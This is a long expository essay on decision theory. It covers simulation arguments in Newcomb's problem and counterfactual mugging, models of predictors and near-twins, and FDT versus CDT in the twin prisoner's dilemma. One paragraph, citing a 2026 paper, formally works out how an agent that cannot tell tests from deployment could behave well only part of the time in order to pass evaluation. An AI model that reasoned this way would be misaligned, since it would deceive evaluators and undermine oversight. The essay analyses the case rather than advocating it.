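A predictor could also be right 75% of the time by running a simulation every time but employing a careless assistant, a character of Neal's, who gets the contents of the opaque box wrong in a quarter of cases. Every history then contains two choices, so thirders and halfers agree on a credence of 1/2 in being simulated. One-boxing in the simulation raises the chance of a full box from 1/4 to 3/4, which is worth M/2. One-boxing is therefore better for a causal agent if ½ × M/2 is above ½ × 1,000, which means M must be above 2,000.

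The thirder's threshold is unchanged, but the halfer's has fallen from $3,000 to $2,000. A halfer who could win $2,500 would have to find out whether the predictor tosses coins or employs a careless assistant, even though this doesn't affect the value of either policy. Cooper and colleagues prove that a causal agent with SIA never has this problem, because its stable policies don't depend on the details of the simulation model.

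### More than one simulation

The agent's credence in being simulated is 1/2 if the predictor runs one simulation, but running more need not change the agent's choice. Suppose the predictor runs *n* simulations and acts on one of them at random. With SIA, the agent's credence in being simulated is n/(n + 1), and a simulation's choice has a 1/n chance of taking effect. The expected gain from one-boxing is 1,000,000/(n + 1) and the expected loss is 1,000/(n + 1), so the agent one-boxes for every *n*.

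Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If every instance one-boxes with probability p, a simulation's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The agent's credence in being a simulation is 3/4, so the causal advantage of one-boxing is

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − ¼ × 1,000

If p is 1, this expression is negative. The other simulations have already settled the vote, so the agent does better by taking the extra $1,000. The best policy is to one-box with a probability of about 0.99983, where the expression is zero. This policy is worth eight cents more than a guaranteed $1,000,000. Neal thinks even this small gain refutes the idea that the real and simulated agents are one person who must always choose alike.

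The expression is also negative if p is 0, so two-boxing every time is a stable policy as well. An agent that expects its other instances to two-box can't change the majority on its own and ends up with $1,000. A causal agent can thus fail in Newcomb's problem even if it fully accounts for the possibility that it is a simulation. It fails for the same reason as Dai's driver, who would exit at X because he expected to exit at Y.

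### Boxes made of glass

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. Demski uses this version in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, with $100 in the small box and $1,000 in the large one. Omega first simulates the agent in front of two full boxes. If the simulation takes only the large box, Omega puts the real agent in front of two full boxes too. Otherwise, the real agent finds the large box empty.

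Now the agent sees that both boxes are full. Neal reports that advocates of both CDT and EDT widely consider it rational to take both boxes. But an agent with that policy will never see a full large box outside the simulation, and it will receive $100.

Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the large box when both are full. The simulation always happens, and the real agent sees two full boxes with probability p, so SIA weights the two possibilities in the ratio 1 : p. If the simulation takes only the large box, the real agent will see two full boxes and can expect 1,000p + 1,100(1 − p) = 1,100 − 100p dollars. If the simulation takes both, the real agent will get $100. For the real agent, leaving the small box costs $100. The weighted advantage of taking only the large box is

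1 × (1,000 − 100p) − p × 100 = 1,000 − 200p

which is positive for every p. The only stable policy is therefore p = 1, and the agent goes home with $1,000. An agent with this policy has a credence of 1/2 in being simulated, whether it uses SIA or SSA.

Omega's rule depends only on what the agent would do in front of two full boxes. Neal notes that predicting the agent's actual choice might be impossible. If an agent takes both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty, any prediction will be wrong.

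Demski was interested in this case because it causes trouble for an agent that assumes that what it observes is real. If the agent is certain that the full boxes are real and that Omega is never wrong, it must also be certain that it will take only the large box. An EDT agent then can't calculate the value of taking both, because it would have to condition on an event with probability zero. Playing many times wouldn't help it learn the answer, because it would see a full large box in reality only when it went on to leave the small one, and a simulation that took both would shut down without reporting back.

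The trouble disappears if the agent thinks it might be in the simulation, because seeing a full box then doesn't tell it what it will do, or even whether the box is really full. Demski had previously represented decision problems as Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how variables depend on each other. He realised that his way of using them made it "impossible to update on something and still have rational doubt in it". In a memoryless Cartesian environment, an agent can do both by conditioning on the fact that it *sees* two full boxes. This rules out every state in which it would see an empty box, but the boxes it sees could still be either real or simulated.

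A developer who tests an agent before using it creates a similar problem. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes "simulation problems" in which an agent reaches deployment only if it behaves well in every test, and gets nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent can't distinguish tests from deployment, and that in deployment bad behaviour is worth 3 to it and good behaviour is worth 1. With one test, an agent that behaves well with probability p has an expected payoff of p × [p + 3(1 − p)] = 3p − 2p², so it does best by behaving well three quarters of the time. With two tests, its expected payoff is 3p² − 2p³, and it does best by behaving well every time. Always behaving badly is also stable with two tests, because the agent would gain nothing by behaving well in only one of them.

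### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the real and simulated choices belong to different histories. An agent that sees heads and is asked for $100 is either real, if the coin landed heads, or simulated, if it landed tails.

With SIA, as before, a causal agent gives each possibility a credence of 1/2 and pays. SSA gives the same credences and choice, because each history contains only one instance that sees heads. Under either rule, the agent pays because it might be the simulated copy. It updates on what it sees by ruling out that it is the real agent after tails, but it remains only 50% confident that the coin landed heads.

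The two rules can lead to different choices if Omega runs the simulation however the coin lands but ignores the result on heads. There are then two instances on heads and one on tails, and SIA gives each a credence of 1/3. For a prize of X dollars, a thirder compares ⅓ × X with ⅓ × 100 and pays if X is above 100, which is also the right threshold for a policy chosen in advance. A halfer has a credence of 1/2 in being the simulation after tails and only 1/4 in being the real agent after heads, so it pays if X is above 50. With a $60 prize, a halfer would pay, even though the policy of paying loses $20 on average. With SIA, an extra simulation that has no effect reduces the values of both acts in the same proportion, so it can't change the choice.

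Vladimir Nesov's original post, *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which heads and tails have the opposite roles, includes two details that don't fit easily with the simulation argument: the agent's choice will change nothing else in reality, and Omega is absolutely honest. If Omega predicts by simulation, the simulated agent hears the same story as the real one, but much of it is false, because the coin landed the other way and the simulated agent's choice determines whether the real agent receives $10,000. If the agent could trust Omega to be honest even inside a simulation, it could infer that it was real, and a causal agent would keep its $100. Nesov writes only that Omega can "compute the counterfactual truth", so Omega need not simulate the agent.

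### What the simulation has to share with the agent

The simulation argument requires the simulation to have the same experiences as the real agent. If the simulation in Newcomb's problem could tell from a sign on the wall that it was a simulation, the best policy would be to one-box when the sign is there and two-box when it isn't. This policy would earn the real agent $1,001,000 and make the prediction wrong. An accurate predictor therefore has to keep the simulation from learning that it is a simulation.

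Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what a system does, whatever the system is made of, so a simulation could have experiences. Someone who thinks a simulation would be unconscious, and who knows that they are conscious, can conclude that they are not simulated. Neal thinks this person should take both boxes, as they should with a predictor who only sorts people into types.

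Neal also doubts that accurate simulations of people are possible. Quantum mechanics rules out an exact copy of a brain's physical state, and he expects that some people's decisions would depend on details that even a very good simulation would get wrong. A program on a digital computer is much easier to predict, because the predictor can copy it exactly and run the copy on a faster machine. But he leaves open whether two runs of the same program would be two conscious beings or one, and whether the right choice for such a program is the same as for a human.

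The theorem also requires the simulation to want what the real agent wants. Aaronson says in a comment under his post that, by assumption, a simulated person still aims to maximise the real person's earnings. Neal points out that the predictor will probably end the simulation soon after the simulation has chosen, so the simulation has nothing to gain for itself. But he thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care about the real agent, since it has almost the same thoughts and can never be sure that it isn't the real agent. The assumption is easier to accept if the agent intends to give the money to charity, because a simulation with the same aim has its own reason to want the box full.

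Several of Aaronson's readers doubted that an accurate predictor would need a copy of the person. One of them imagined that Aaronson's solution had become famous. The predictor could then check whether a person knew and accepted the argument, and it would be right about nearly everyone who did. But the person could no longer be a simulation run by the predictor, so the reader concluded that two-boxing would again be the best choice.

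## Predictors and twins that are not exact copies

A predictor could be right about most people by checking whether they accept a certain argument, and a twin's choices may resemble the agent's without matching them exactly. Neither case involves an exact copy of the agent, so Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem doesn't cover them. Cooper and colleagues show that a causal agent can still have beliefs about where it is that make the ex ante optimal policy stable, provided the predictor's or twin's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If the behaviour jumps, sometimes no such beliefs exist.

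### Dependence functions

Their decision problems extend memoryless Cartesian environments. Each problem includes a number of "dependants", which are parts of the world whose behaviour goes along with the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. A dependence function gives the policy of dependant *j* for each policy π that the agent might have:

πⱼ = Fⱼ(π)

Every state in which somebody must act belongs to one of the dependants. In a state that belongs to dependant *j*, an act is drawn at random with the probabilities in πⱼ, independently of all other draws, and the world moves on as before. The agent has no separate place in the problem, because a dependant with Fⱼ(π) = π behaves exactly as the agent does and can stand for the agent or a copy of it. If Fⱼ(π) = π for every dependant, the original theorem applies.

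The agent has only one observation here, which keeps the notation simple. If an agent has several, one can apply the method to each in turn while holding the rest of the policy fixed.

The ex ante utility of π is the expected utility if every dependant follows the policy that its dependence function gives for π. The dependence functions describe what the agent's policy indicates about the rest of the world, whether or not the policy causes any of it.

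### A twin who wakes twice

Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma after robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. But Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming new memories, and she wakes twice and has to choose each time. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times.

Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only Dorothea does. Cooperating therefore costs Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, and Theodora's cooperation is worth 3 to her either way. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate with probability F(p) on each waking. Her ex ante utility is

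U(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

In the first version of the example,

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora is more indecisive than her sister Dorothea. On a given waking, she cooperates with probability 1/6 if Dorothea never cooperates and 5/6 if Dorothea always does.

Theodora needn't simulate anyone to behave this way. But she behaves exactly as if, on each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. At least two of the three simulations cooperate with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora would cooperate with probability

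5/6 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1/6 × (1 − 3p² + 2p³) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Suppose Dorothea adopts this model. There are three simulations on each of two wakings and one real Dorothea, so SIA gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is simulated.

If she is a simulation, her choice matters only if the other two simulations on that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that waking from 1/6 to 5/6. This is worth 3 to Dorothea if Theodora also cooperates on the other waking, which has probability F(p). Cooperating in a simulation is therefore worth 3 × F(p) × 2/3 × 2p(1 − p) = 4p(1 − p)F(p). If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. The causal advantage of cooperating is

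6/7 × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/7 × 2 = [24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2] / 7

The expression in square brackets is also the slope of U(p). It is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88, so both policies are stable. Defecting every time is stable too, because one simulation can't change the majority if the others are certain to defect.

| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Stable? | Ex ante utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 2.08 |
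| About 0.36 | Yes | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | Yes | 2.19 |
| 1 | No | 2.08 |

The best and worst policies both pass the causal test, though the theorem requires this only of the best. Cooperating every time fails the test because the majority is certain to cooperate whatever Dorothea does, so she might as well defect in case she is real.

### When simulations can reproduce the dependence

The three-simulation model works because one can write F(p) as a polynomial in p and q, the probabilities that Dorothea cooperates and defects, without using any negative coefficients. The original formula has a negative term, but p + q = 1, so one can multiply its terms by p + q until they all have degree three:

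F = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²q + (1/2)pq² + (1/6)q³

Each term now corresponds to a possible set of answers from three simulations. Two cooperations and one defection can occur in three orders, each with probability p²q, so the coefficient 5/2 means that Theodora cooperates with probability 5/6 after each order. A negative coefficient would require her to cooperate with a negative probability.

Cooper and colleagues prove that a finite number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function if and only if the probability of each of the dependant's acts is a polynomial that one can write with non-negative coefficients. Any polynomial dependence function that always gives every act a positive probability qualifies, though one may need to rewrite it with a higher degree, which means more simulations.

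A twin who cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p) does not qualify. She defects for certain if Dorothea always defects, so in a simulation model she would have to defect whenever every simulation defects. But she cooperates for certain if Dorothea tosses a fair coin, and a model with finitely many simulations cannot guarantee this, because there is some chance that all of them defect.

The second version of the example has a different obstacle. While Dorothea is choosing, she is under the influence of a drug that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate on both wakings with that same overall probability, so on each waking

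F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1)

Her ex ante utility is now 2 + (0.8p + 0.1) = 2.1 + 0.8p, so her best policy is always to cooperate. But a square root isn't a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations will reproduce Theodora's behaviour exactly.

### Approximating with more and more simulations

Theodora could approximate the dependence function by running N simulations of Dorothea on each waking and using the share that cooperate in place of p in the formula. With a large N, this share will probably be close to p, so Theodora will behave almost as she would under the true dependence function. This method can approximate any continuous dependence function as closely as one likes. Each simulated problem's best policies are stable in that problem, and they approach the best policies in the original problem as the approximation improves.

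For the twins, the model contains 2N simulations in Theodora's mind and one in the drugged Dorothea, whose choice takes effect with probability 0.8. A simulation in Theodora's mind that cooperates raises the chance that she cooperates on both wakings by about 0.4/N. The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore about

2N/(2N + 1) × 3 × 0.4/N − 1/(2N + 1) × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8/(2N + 1)

This is positive, so if N is large enough, the only stable policy is always to cooperate.

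The method has two drawbacks. First, the advantage shrinks to zero as N grows, so Dorothea has no final set of beliefs, only a sequence of models that would each give her a reason to cooperate. Second, almost any policy can be the limit of stable ones if the sequence of approximations is strange enough. For example, adding tiny ripples to Theodora's dependence function hardly changes her behaviour, but it can make the slope of U zero at many new points, each of which is then a stable policy. Cooper and colleagues answer that only some sequences produce such policies, while every sequence has stable policies that approach the best ones.

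### Simulating only small changes

A causal agent can use a different model for each policy it tests, instead of one that is right for every policy, because a policy's stability depends only on how the dependants respond to small changes in it.

The test of whether Dorothea should always cooperate uses the value and slope of F at p = 1, which are √0.9 (about 0.949) and about 0.422. Suppose that on each waking Theodora runs one simulation, and cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if the simulation defects. This model gives the correct value and slope of F at p = 1. It is wrong for a Dorothea who always defects, because Theodora would then cooperate with probability 0.316, not 0.527, but this doesn't affect the test at p = 1.

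There are now three instances, one in the drugged Dorothea and two in Theodora. In Theodora, cooperating is worth 3 × 0.949 × 0.422 = 1.2, and in Dorothea it costs 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The causal advantage of cooperating is

2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6 ≈ 0.27

so the policy is stable.

Such a model exists at a given policy if and only if the dependence function is differentiable there. The slope can be steep, because a majority vote among many simulations responds sharply to a small change in p. The twin who cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p) can also be modeled. At p = 1/2 this probability is 1 and its slope is zero, so we can test that policy by treating her as always cooperating.

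The number of simulations now depends on the policy that Dorothea expects to follow, but she doesn't think that deviating from that policy would change the number. She treats her policy as evidence about which simulations exist and her act as a cause of what they do.

### Generalised generalised thirding

The last method dispenses with simulations. Cooper and colleagues call it "generalised generalised thirding", since it extends generalised thirding, their name for SIA. For each dependant, it uses a weight and a transformation function. The weight ρⱼ says how heavily to count the possibility of being dependant *j*. The transformation function τⱼ says what dependant *j* would do if the agent were in its place and chose a given act. Both can vary with the policy π under test, and they must satisfy

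Fⱼ(π + ε(π′ − π)) = Fⱼ(π) + ερⱼ[τⱼ(π′) − Fⱼ(π)] + a remainder that shrinks faster than ε

Here π′ is any other policy, and τⱼ(π′) is the average of τⱼ over the acts that π′ might select. If the agent's policy moves a little towards always doing *a*, the dependant's policy moves towards τⱼ(*a*) at ρⱼ times the speed.

With only two acts, the condition is easier to read. Let τ(C) and τ(D) be the dependant's probabilities of cooperating if the agent cooperates or defects in its place. Then

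- p × τ(C) + (1 − p) × τ(D) = F(p);
- ρ × [τ(C) − τ(D)] = the slope of F at p.

The first line makes the dependant behave correctly on average if the agent follows its policy, and the second makes it respond correctly to small changes.

The agent's credence in being at a state s is

P(s) = ρ(s) · E[#(s)] / Σ ρ(s′) · E[#(s′)]

where ρ(s) is the weight of the dependant to which s belongs, and the sum runs over every state where the agent might be. This is the SIA formula with weights added. An exact copy can have a weight of 1 and do whatever the agent chooses, so if every dependant is an exact copy, the formula reduces to SIA.

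In the second version of the twins' problem, Theodora can have a weight of 2, with

τ(C) = (0.3 + 0.6p) / √(0.8p + 0.1)
τ(D) = (0.1 + 0.6p) / √(0.8p + 0.1)

The drugged Dorothea can have a weight of 1, with τ(C) = 0.9 and τ(D) = 0.1. Theodora's two wakings count for 4 in total and Dorothea's choice counts for 1, so Dorothea's credence that she is at one of Theodora's wakings is 4/5.

If she is, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that waking by 0.2/√(0.8p + 0.1). Theodora cooperates on the other waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), so the square roots cancel and the expected gain is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If Dorothea is herself, cooperating costs 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore

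4/5 × 0.6 − 1/5 × 1.6 = 0.16

for every p, and the only stable policy is always to cooperate.

Cooper and colleagues instead give the drugged Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and assume that her choice takes effect unchanged. The credences are then 5/6 and 1/6, and the advantage is 1/6. These values satisfy the first of the two conditions only at p = 1/2, but the slip doesn't affect the conclusion, because the comparison between acts depends only on the second condition.

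The method works for any differentiable dependence function, but the weight can't be too small, because a small weight requires the agent's act to have a large effect on the dependant, and probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

One can usually think of the weight as a number of simulations, but the two numbers can differ. Cooper and colleagues give the example F(p) = 16p⁴/(1 + 16p⁴), which has a slope of 2 at p = 1/2. A weight of 2 is enough in this case if the agent's act completely determines what the dependant does. No model with two simulations can match this, because the simulations might produce different acts, and then they couldn't both determine the outcome. A majority vote among five simulations reaches a slope of only 1.875, so a majority vote would need seven.

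### Why the number of simulations makes no difference

Dorothea has no way to tell which of these models is right. In the first version, Theodora might run a fourth simulation on each waking and ignore its answer. SIA would then give Dorothea a credence of 8/9 in being simulated instead of 6/7. But she would have a 1/4 chance of being the simulation that Theodora ignores, so the expected effect of her choice if she is simulated would fall by a quarter. The causal advantage of cooperating becomes

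8/9 × 3p(1 − p)F(p) − 1/9 × 2 = [24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2] / 9

The expression in brackets is the same as before, so the same policies are stable.

The general proof by Cooper and colleagues rests on one equation. For any policy π and act *a*,

D_a U(π) = W × [causal value of *a* − causal value of π]

As before, D_a U(π) is the rate at which ex ante utility changes as the policy moves towards always doing *a*. W is the total weight, the sum of ρ(s) · E[#(s)] over every state where the agent might be. In a simulation model, W is the expected number of instances. Since the left-hand side depends only on the dependence functions and the payoffs, a model with a larger W must have proportionally smaller differences between the causal values, but the same differences are positive.

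For a Dorothea who always cooperates in the second version, the left-hand side is zero for cooperating, so comparing the two acts directly is easiest. The total weight times the causal advantage of cooperating should equal the slope of U, which is 0.8.

| Model of Theodora at p = 1 | Total weight | Credence in being at one of her wakings | Causal advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulation per waking | 3 | 67% | 0.27 |
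| A weight of 2 | 5 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 100 simulations per waking | 201 | 99.5% | 0.004 |

The same equation implies that, if the dependence functions are differentiable, π is stable if and only if D_a U(π) ≤ 0 for every act *a*. Oesterheld and Conitzer found the same condition for exact copies. Every ex ante optimal policy satisfies it, but so do some worse policies.

### A predictor that notices any chance at all

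The proof needs the dependence functions to be smooth, and Cooper and colleagues show that some such restriction is unavoidable. In their example, an agent has a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor worked out whether the agent would drink the wine with any positive probability, and poisoned it if so. For the agent, drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100.

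If the agent drinks with probability p, its ex ante utility is −100p, so the only optimal policy is never to drink. But the predictor's dependence function jumps from never poisoning at p = 0 to always poisoning at any higher p.

According to the impossibility theorem, no theory about where the agent is can both meet two requirements and make the agent content never to drink.

- It is *faithful*. If the problem contains an exact copy of the agent that has some chance of existing, the agent gives some credence to being that copy, and believes that choosing an act there makes the copy more likely to do it than choosing any other act would.
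- It is not *fanciful*. The agent gives no credence to being in a state that has no chance of occurring under its policy.

Suppose the agent expects never to drink. The predictor then leaves the wine alone, so an agent without fanciful beliefs is certain that it isn't looking at poisoned wine. If its beliefs are also faithful, it gives some credence to being the person with the bottle, who would gain 1 by drinking. It might instead be the predictor, but poisoning the wine makes no difference if nobody is going to drink it. Drinking therefore looks better, so the optimal policy isn't stable.

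The impossibility result depends on a predictor that can distinguish a probability of zero from one of a billionth. Suppose the predictor instead runs N simulations and poisons the wine if any of them drinks. The dependence function is then the polynomial 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and the original theorem applies. The best policy is to drink with a probability of about 1/(202N), which is about one in 20,000 if N is 100. A causal agent with SIA can stick to this policy, which approaches "never drink" as N grows. The impossibility therefore concerns an idealised predictor, though one that reads the probabilities directly from the agent's program might come close.

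Dropping the ban on fanciful beliefs doesn't help much. Cooper and colleagues consider an agent whose dependants choose twice between two acts, with a payoff that depends on how often they choose the second. The dependants' probability of choosing it is p rounded down to the nearest 1/n, so a graph of F looks like a staircase. Each policy on a step is optimal for a range of possible payoffs. The agent's beliefs about where it is can't depend on its payoffs, so they have to make the policy stable across the whole range. They can do this only if the agent believes that its act has no effect on what the dependant does. The agent is then indifferent between its acts, so every randomised policy is stable, including very bad ones.

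### Coins that land independently

The theorem also requires each instance to have its own source of randomness. The counterexample is a variant of the "adversarial offer" from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), which uses such offers to argue that CDT leads agents to lose money voluntarily.

In the variant, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor has already simulated the agent and put $3 in whichever box the simulation didn't take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor chose a box at random.

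If the real agent and the simulation can randomise independently, the best policy is to pick a box by tossing a coin. The real agent finds the $3 half the time and makes $0.50 on average. Tossing a coin is also the only stable policy for a causal agent with SIA.

If their coins always land the same way, however, the real agent always picks the empty box, so the best policy is to take neither. But a causal agent that expects to take neither will think each box has a 50% chance of holding $3. If it is real, taking a box gains it $0.50 on average. If it is simulated, its choice doesn't matter, because the real agent won't take a box. It therefore prefers to take a box.

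Changing the agent's initial beliefs about its own choices doesn't help, because at least one box will always seem worth buying. If it thinks its simulation is more likely to take box 1, then box 2 is more likely to hold the money. If it thinks the two are equally likely, each box is worth $1.50 on average.

A variant with four simulations shows why the models treat each simulation as making a separate choice. The predictor now puts money in a box only if all four simulations do the same thing. The best policy is to take a box only about 5% of the time and to favour one of them, say box 1, by about four to one. Suppose the agent, when it imagines being the prediction, thinks its one act stands for its whole policy. It would then want the predictor to expect it to take box 2, because this would put the money in box 1, the box it favours. The real agent would also rather take box 2, which is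 more likely to be full. The agent therefore prefers box 2 in both cases, so the best policy isn't stable. The policy is stable if the agent instead thinks that, as a simulation, it makes only one of the four choices, because choosing box 2 then affects the prediction only in the rare case that the other three simulations choose it too.

### Whether the beliefs justify the policy

Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, not just for the good policies themselves. But they may have only rewritten the ex ante calculation in causal terms.

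A point in favour of these beliefs is that they can't depend on the payoffs. Dorothea's credence in being at one of Theodora's wakings comes from the dependence functions and the layout of the problem. If the prison sentences changed, the same rule would have to make the new best policy stable, so nobody can choose the beliefs to suit the answer. This is a real constraint, since the wine and the staircase show that some problems have no satisfactory beliefs of this kind.

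However, the weights and transformation functions come from the slope of F, which also determines the slope of U. The proof is largely an application of the chain rule, with one group of terms labelled "credence" and another "causal effect". It is unclear why the first group should count as credences. Dorothea could be 67%, 80% or 99.5% confident that she is at one of Theodora's wakings, and no evidence would favour one figure over another. By contrast, if a predictor really runs simulations, the agent could in principle find out how many. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* also defends SIA on grounds unrelated to choice, but it is hard to imagine anyone reaching Dorothea's weights that way.

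The beliefs are also odd in themselves. Dorothea thinks she is probably in Theodora's position, yet when she considers what to do there, she counts only Dorothea's prison sentence. Theodora is just as self-interested and would count her own. Simulations of Dorothea could plausibly share her aims, but this version of the case need not involve any simulations.

The definitions don't even require a dependant to have a mind. In one version of the smoking lesion problem, an agent who smokes with probability p has the lesion with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. Smoking has a utility of 1 and the lesion has a utility of −100. If the lesion is a dependant with a weight of 1, the agent has a credence of 1/2 in being the lesion. It then expects refraining to be better than smoking by ½ × 0.8 × 100 − ½ × 1 = 39.5, so it refrains, as an EDT agent would on the standard reading. No causal decision theorist would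 accept this as a reason to refrain, because the agent isn't a lesion and its choice doesn't affect whether it has one.

The ex ante standard raises a similar doubt, since a causal agent that plans too late to affect a prediction won't plan to one-box. Cooper and colleagues give the case of a predictor that relies on the agent's genes. The evidential standard favours one-boxing there, and a causal agent that uses generalised generalised thirding will favour it too. But the agent has no causal reason to care about the evidential standard.

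How far the beliefs justify the policy therefore depends on how the prediction or resemblance comes about. If Dorothea had evidence that Theodora decides by imagining her sister's reasoning three times, a credence of 6/7 in being one of those imagined Dorotheas would be a belief about the world and would give her a causal reason to cooperate. If she knows only that her choices and Theodora's tend to go together, the weights restate that correlation, and a causal agent who rejected the correlation as a reason for acting could reject the weights on the same grounds.

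## What counts as the agent, and why twins cooperate

A defender of FDT could answer that if Dorothea rejects the correlation as a reason to cooperate, she has miscounted the agents. If both sisters decide by running the same computation, and Dorothea *is* that computation, then there is only one decision, with effects in both rooms.

The disagreement is easier to see without the drugs. Suppose the sisters are exact psychological twins who each choose once, in separate rooms. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and if they differ, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a twin's own payoff by 2 and raises her sister's by 3.

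### Bodies and computations

An agent ontology is a view of what the deciding agent is. On a physicalist ontology, the agent is one physical system, such as the woman in this room. On an algorithmic ontology, the agent is a computation, which may run in several places.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this distinction one axis of a grid in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation that Rob Bensinger published in August 2021. (OP is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker.) The other axes are whether the agent reasons causally or evidentially, and whether it updates on its observations before choosing. Garrabrant thinks most decision theorists haven't really considered the algorithmic ontology, and he reads the FDT paper mainly as an argument for it. The grid has eight cells:

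| The agent is | It reasons | If it updates | If it doesn't update | Against an exact twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physical system | Causally | CDT | Updateless CDT | Defects |
| One physical system | Evidentially | EDT | Updateless EDT | Cooperates |
| A computation | Causally | Timeless decision theory | FDT | Cooperates |
| A computation | Evidentially | Algorithmic EDT | UDT, as Dai prefers it | Cooperates |

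The names match the theories only loosely. Bensinger thinks Yudkowsky and Soares meant FDT to be neutral between causal and evidential reasoning, though they explained it in causal terms. Demski would also count some theories that update as FDT. Updating makes no difference to the twins, because they observe nothing that bears on their choice. It does matter in counterfactual mugging, where timeless decision theory refuses to pay and FDT pays.

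MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) formalise distinctions of this kind in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They start by asking how my decision should affect my beliefs about outcomes. If an act makes me see myself as a certain type of person, it may also change what I expect of people like me. Mechanised graphs can represent this because they have extra nodes for the rules that determine each variable, including the agent's decision rule.

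The algorithmic ontology can make cooperation with a distant copy seem less mysterious. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found it strange, almost magical, that someone could control what their copy writes on a whiteboard light-years away. In *Notes on Can you control the past*, Soares replies that much of the strangeness comes from using "you" for a single physical instance of an algorithm that runs in more than one place.

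### Whether the twins test the decision rule

Yudkowsky and Soares present the twins' dilemma as a case in which FDT outperforms CDT. In September 2022, a LessWrong contributor objected that this comparison confuses two questions, because FDT, as they formulate it, differs from CDT both in its ontology and in not updating. Updating is irrelevant to the twins' dilemma, so the difference between how FDT twins and CDT twins behave comes entirely from the ontology.

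Once we fix what counts as the agent, the two decision rules agree. If the agent is a computation, a causal agent that updates also cooperates, because its choice determines both acts, so the only possible outcomes are 3 and 2. If the agent is one woman in one room, a causal agent defects even if it doesn't update. The contributor compared FDT and CDT to two hedonistic utilitarians who disagree only about which beings are conscious. They would give different advice about many cases, but that wouldn't be evidence for or against the ethical theory they share.

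The contributor made a similar point about the smoking lesion, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that EDT wrongly refrains from smoking. But suppose an evidential agent thinks of itself as an algorithm, and knows that if it smoked, its decision theory would be the reason. The correlation between smoking and cancer comes from people who smoke for other reasons, so it provides little evidence about this agent. An evidential agent with the same ontology as FDT can therefore smoke too.

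Agents who adopt the algorithmic ontology do better in the twins' dilemma, but the contributor concluded that good results can't be a reason to identify with one's algorithm. The contributor invented "genetic decision theory" to show why. Its followers believe that an agent is its genetic material, and they reason causally from there. Identical twins who follow it consider themselves a single agent, so they cooperate and get 3 each, while CDT twins get 2. Nobody would take this as a reason to identify with their genes.

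Several readers replied that genetic decision theory is wrong about the world. A genetic decision theorist will cooperate with an identical twin who follows CDT, and get 0. Someone who grew up with a twin and often saw her choose differently has good evidence that they aren't one agent. We can therefore test an ontology by whether it predicts what the twin will do. The contributor agreed that the genetic ontology was bad, and said that people should argue about ontologies on these grounds, not by comparing payoffs.

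The test has to involve more than one pair of twins. If both sisters accept genetic decision theory, each correctly expects the other to cooperate. But if we keep their genes the same and change how one of them reasons, their choices differ. Two unrelated people who reason identically will still make the same choice. Shared reasoning therefore predicts whether two people will choose alike better than shared genes do.

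However, this test can't distinguish the physicalist ontology from the algorithmic one when the twins are exact. A physicalist Dorothea who follows CDT can be certain that Theodora will choose as she does, while denying that her own choice settles Theodora's. She expects both of them to defect, whereas an algorithmic Dorothea expects both to cooperate, and each is right about her own case. Neither ontology's predictions would therefore turn out false, however often we watched such twins.

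Payoffs are unlikely to settle the matter either. Jesse Clifton and a co-author argue that "winning" gives very little guidance about which norms of rationality to follow. Using it as a standard requires defining it, and they think this either leaves a very wide range of decisions rational or brings in an objective that needs a separate defence. In the twins' dilemma, a causal agent can say that she did as well as she could, given what Theodora was going to do, while an FDT agent can say that twins who reason as she does end up with more.

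The algorithmic ontology is also less helpful if the twins aren't quite identical. The usual statement of the case, which LessWrong reproduces in *Psychological Twin Prisoner’s Dilemma*, says that the twins "know that they reason the same way", which could be true even if their reasoning differs in its details. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2022) argues that real agents would only approximate FDT and would run similar algorithms, not the same one. If Dorothea reasons causally about the output of *her* algorithm, she treats the output of Theodora's slightly different algorithm as fixed, so she defects.

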